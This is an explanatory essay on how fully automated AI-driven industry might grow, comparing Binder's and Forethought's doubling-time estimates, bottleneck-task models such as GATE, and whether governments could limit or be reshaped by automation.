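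Robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Binder's article says that even a tenfold rise in their cost wouldn't affect growth significantly. The effect is larger in the technical series, where the doubling time at today's hours rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robots and computing both cost ten times as much. That is still very fast, but robots that wear out in a few months could slow growth about as much as expensive ones.

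### Delays, chips and electricity

Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because machines waiting for a building could otherwise have been making more machines. The series illustrates this with a single industry. If its equipment could reproduce itself at rate *a* without delays, and new equipment takes *τ* years to start work, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gτ*).

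If *a* is 0.8 a year, the industry doubles in about 10 months with no delay, 14 months with a six-month delay and 22 months with a two-year delay.

The delays in Binder's table are short, averaging six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A later part of the series gives each industry its own delay but excludes time spent waiting in a queue. That is reasonable once every industry has grown to the right size, but less realistic at the start, when builders may wait more than two years for a large transformer. The fastest case in that part also assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays entirely, including waits for permits, which implies that governments and their citizens have already agreed to the projects.

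Industry averages can also hide a shortage of a single product. In the discussion of the first part, a reader suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted it, because chip production needs only a small share of the economy's equipment, but he said he hadn't investigated it in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger industry. ASML's machines, for example, could be a tiny part of total spending, yet a shortage of them could delay every advanced chip plant. The calculation also treats the United States as an economy that doesn't trade, although the country now depends on Taiwan for most of its advanced chips.

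Ores are less of a problem. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so even large cost increases would slow growth only slightly. Oil is scarcer, and building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. The economy would double in about 18 months with solar panels and batteries, or about 17 with nuclear power. The solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was not enough.

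Some of his other assumptions lead him to underestimate growth. Factories without people need no offices or canteens, and manufacturers could bring back older methods that used more labour and fewer machines. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might need less equipment per tonne than a 2017 mill with five, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. With changes like these, but still no new technology, the series estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

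### Why the first doubling takes longer

Yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few factories that make machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to that mix using 71 broader industries, with consumption held at its present level. It uses electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of progress, since every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of equipment to build.

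Without construction delays, utilities take 4.3 years to double at today's working hours, or 2.4 years if everything runs round the clock. With round-the-clock operation, a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment saves at most a few months, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

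In the model, a planner chooses the best investments for the whole economy. Real investors would probably hesitate at first and sometimes build the wrong things. But companies might have built many robots and machine tools before AI could do everything, which would give the economy a head start.

Even a small group of investors could start the process. In a simpler calculation, they put a fixed share of GDP into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%. Discouraging most investors would therefore delay automation by years but not stop it, unless the remaining few were also stopped.

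### Forethought's stages and estimates

Forethought describes an industrial explosion in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise output about tenfold. In the second, fully autonomous factories build more factories and robots. In the third, very small machines build things far faster than large ones can. Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots would double about once a year at the start of the second stage, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

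It gets to a year in two ways. The first is to ask how long a factory would take to produce equipment worth as much as its own:

doubling time = value of the equipment ÷ value added each year.

Forethought's appendix prints this fraction upside down. It also gives American manufacturing's 2022 output as $2.6 billion and its equipment as $5.4 billion, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, but both figures should be in trillions. Binder's series, which uses the same agency's accounts, puts all private equipment and buildings in the country at about $27 trillion, so manufacturers must own far more than $5.4 billion worth. Neither error changes the result of 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. Forethought reduces this to roughly one year because AI could run the factories better.

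The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. The appendix also inverts this ratio, which should be the robot's cost divided by the value of its yearly work. Calculated that way, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories raises this to one or two years, and saving on human designers and managers lowers it to about one year.

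The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method and puts less weight on the second. At the end of its appendix, Forethought also gives a more cautious real-world range of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Forethought expects growth to speed up after this. Robots get cheaper as producers gain experience, so each robot takes less time to pay for another. Based on past industries, Forethought estimates that the robots' growth rate would double after their number had doubled one to five times.

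Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years in total, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, since a rat population can double in about six weeks and a fruit fly population in days.

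The animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not how soon engineers could match it. Construction delays would also limit the acceleration. In the formula above, with a six-month delay, doubling *a* from 0.8 to 1.6 shortens the doubling time from 14 months to about 8½, rather than halving it to 7. Each further doubling of *a* helps less unless construction also gets faster.

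### If people must still do one task in 20

Binder and Forethought both assume full automation, but Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would matter less than people think. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers, because everyone released from the other 19 could help with the remaining one.

Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, five to each, and every product needs all 20 tasks in fixed proportions. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and can do as much of each as anyone wants. Output can't rise until some of the other 95 workers join the five doing the last task, because those five still work at the same speed.

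| Share of the 95 who move | People on the last task | Limit on output | Time to reach it at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | No increase | – |
| A quarter | 28.75 | 5.75 times | 2.5 years |
| Half | 52.5 | 10.5 times | 3.4 years |
| All | 100 | 20 times | 4.3 years |

Growth is therefore twentyfold at most, and only if every released worker learns the last task and moves to where the work is. Training an electrician takes about as long as the twentyfold growth. AI instructions through an earpiece might shorten the training, but the last jobs may also be scattered across many countries.

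Binder's main reply is that engineers would probably automate the last tasks before output had grown twentyfold. If they started from today's economy, they would have more than 4.3 years to do this, since the first two doublings alone take 6.6 years in the case with a half-year delay. They would also have far more AI to help them. But the last tasks would presumably be the hardest, and the law might require a person for some of them.

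The twentyfold limit also depends on how much work is left for people. It would be a hundredfold if they had to do one task in 100, and fivefold if they had to do one in five.

### How economic models treat bottleneck tasks

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because companies can often use more of one kind of work and less of another. A data-centre builder with plenty of AI designers and few electricians can have the AIs design electrical rooms that factory workers assemble. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another.

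Epoch AI uses it in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy. GATE combines the amounts *Tᵢ* of all the different tasks into one total, *T*:

*T* = (∫₀¹ *Tᵢ*^*ρ* d*i*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

The model assumes that σ is below 1, which makes *ρ* negative. A shortage of one task then limits the total, however much there is of the others. If AI does 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts, *T* approaches *h* × 0.05^(1/*ρ*), where *h* is the number of people doing each remaining task relative to before. The value of *h* is 1 if nobody moves to the remaining tasks and 20 if everyone does. GATE lets its users choose between the same two cases.

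| σ | *ρ* | Limit if nobody moves | Limit if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (fixed proportions) | Very large and negative | No increase | 20 times |
| 0.2 | −4 | 2.1 times | 42 times |
| 0.5 | −1 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 160,000 times | 3.2 million times |

The result depends mainly on σ. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the limit by a factor of more than 75,000, while moving every worker raises it by a factor of only 20. Binder's twentyfold growth would be possible even if nobody moved, provided σ was at least 0.5. These limits apply to the total amount of work, which GATE then combines with equipment and natural resources, so output would rise by a different amount. Nobody can yet measure σ for an economy in which AI does 95% of the work, and estimates from today's economy may be a poor guide.

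GATE doesn't distinguish physical from mental tasks, but *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) does. It builds on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does all essential work and wages shrink to almost nothing as a share of income. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and touch are harder than logic for computers but easier for people. In Bara's model, if AI can never do some essential physical tasks, workers keep a fixed share of income. The model assumes that σ is 1 between physical and mental work, so output has no ceiling, but growth is slower. If each kind of work counts for half, and computing power grows by 20% a year with no other improvements, output grows by 10%.

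Bara's numerical example is about tasks that are merely very expensive to automate. In it, AI takes over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The 92 years depend heavily on the assumption that computing grows by about 22% a year. The capacity of the large AI sites that the IEA tracks has recently grown about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, AI would take over physical work after about 16 years, although computing can't keep growing so fast without more factories and power stations. The example also measures the difficulty of physical work only by the computing it needs, while several of the problems with robot hands are mechanical.

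A more general objection is that forecasts of explosive growth assume that returns to new equipment never diminish. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces this assumption to models in which output is proportional to capital. Binder's method makes a similar assumption, that doubling every input doubles output. That seems reasonable for factories, which companies can copy, but less so for things they can't make more of, such as river water for cooling or land where neighbours will accept a power station. Binder's figures on ores and fuel answer part of the objection, but his calculation doesn't account for whether neighbours will accept new construction.

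### Whether governments could refuse

Binder expects regulation to slow automation but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, companies could build in a neighbouring state. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have much more industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from obtaining the robots and AI, and any country that allowed them would be far richer within a few years.

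Small differences in policy would quickly lead to large differences in output. Binder's series gives the example of two equal-sized countries that could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output after two years, and much of that output could be weapons.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian governments would have an advantage in this competition. They might build industry with AI faster than their rivals even if those rivals develop more capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests two reasons: such governments can make their people save more, and they may have weaker environmental rules. They could also ignore the kind of local opposition that has stopped data centres in America.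 But government support doesn't guarantee faster deployment, as Baidu's driverless taxis in China show.

An early lead would matter more if growth kept accelerating. Two countries that reinvest equally stay the same relative size if the doubling time is constant, but the leader pulls further ahead if larger economies grow faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes that one country or trading bloc might then come to produce almost everything, but only if it started with more than half of world output and made a determined effort to stop others copying its technology. That would be difficult, partly because most of the world's factories are outside whichever country leads. For example, American AI might well direct German workers in German factories, in which case the new machines would be in Germany.

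This dependence on other countries is also the best reason to think coordinated limits could work. Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but for some years it would need ASML's machines, Taiwanese chips and probably Chinese gears. If the main suppliers agreed not to sell to a country that refused the limits, it would have to build those industries itself. Governments did something similar under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. But substitutes for those chemicals were fairly cheap, while a country that gave up automation might be giving up enormous wealth.

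Governments would need to catch cheating early. A country that already had a fully automated economy could quadruple its output in two years, but one starting from an ordinary economy would probably need more than four years to double its electricity supply, and would have to build power stations and factories large enough for satellites to see. Inspectors would therefore have the most time, and suppliers the most influence, at the beginning. Forethought has discussed how industrial competition might shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, though a bargain over how to share the gains might not slow growth.

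Binder's argument is more convincing about a permanent ban than about a delay. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. But if a takeoff would otherwise last months to a few years, such a delay could at least double its length and give governments time to negotiate.

### Rulers who need no workers or soldiers

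Full automation would also make governments less dependent on their citizens. Binder argues that governments have had to take notice of people partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government that owned or taxed automated factories could fund itself without taxing wages and defend itself with machines. He compares this with countries whose rulers get their money from oil and can ignore the population. A country with few people could also become a great military power.

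The Industrial Revolution helped democracies become dominant because countries needed educated and informed citizens to use the new technology, according to Metacast's *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), a podcast listing for an interview with Davidson. If machines no longer need educated workers, governments lose one reason to educate people and listen to them.

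In an interview by Wiblin, the AI researcher David Duvenaud compares ordinary citizens with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Similarly, kings who once had absolute power became figureheads.

Norway is an important exception to the comparison with oil states. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, and its voters kept control of much of the oil money through the state. This suggests that citizens could keep their influence if they secured a share of the factories and legal control of the armed machines before their labour stopped mattering. But Norway's government still needs its people as workers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show that elections and laws alone would be enough.

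As long as some tasks still needed people, the workers who did them could strike. But the fewer such workers there were, the more easily a government could pay them well and ignore everyone else.
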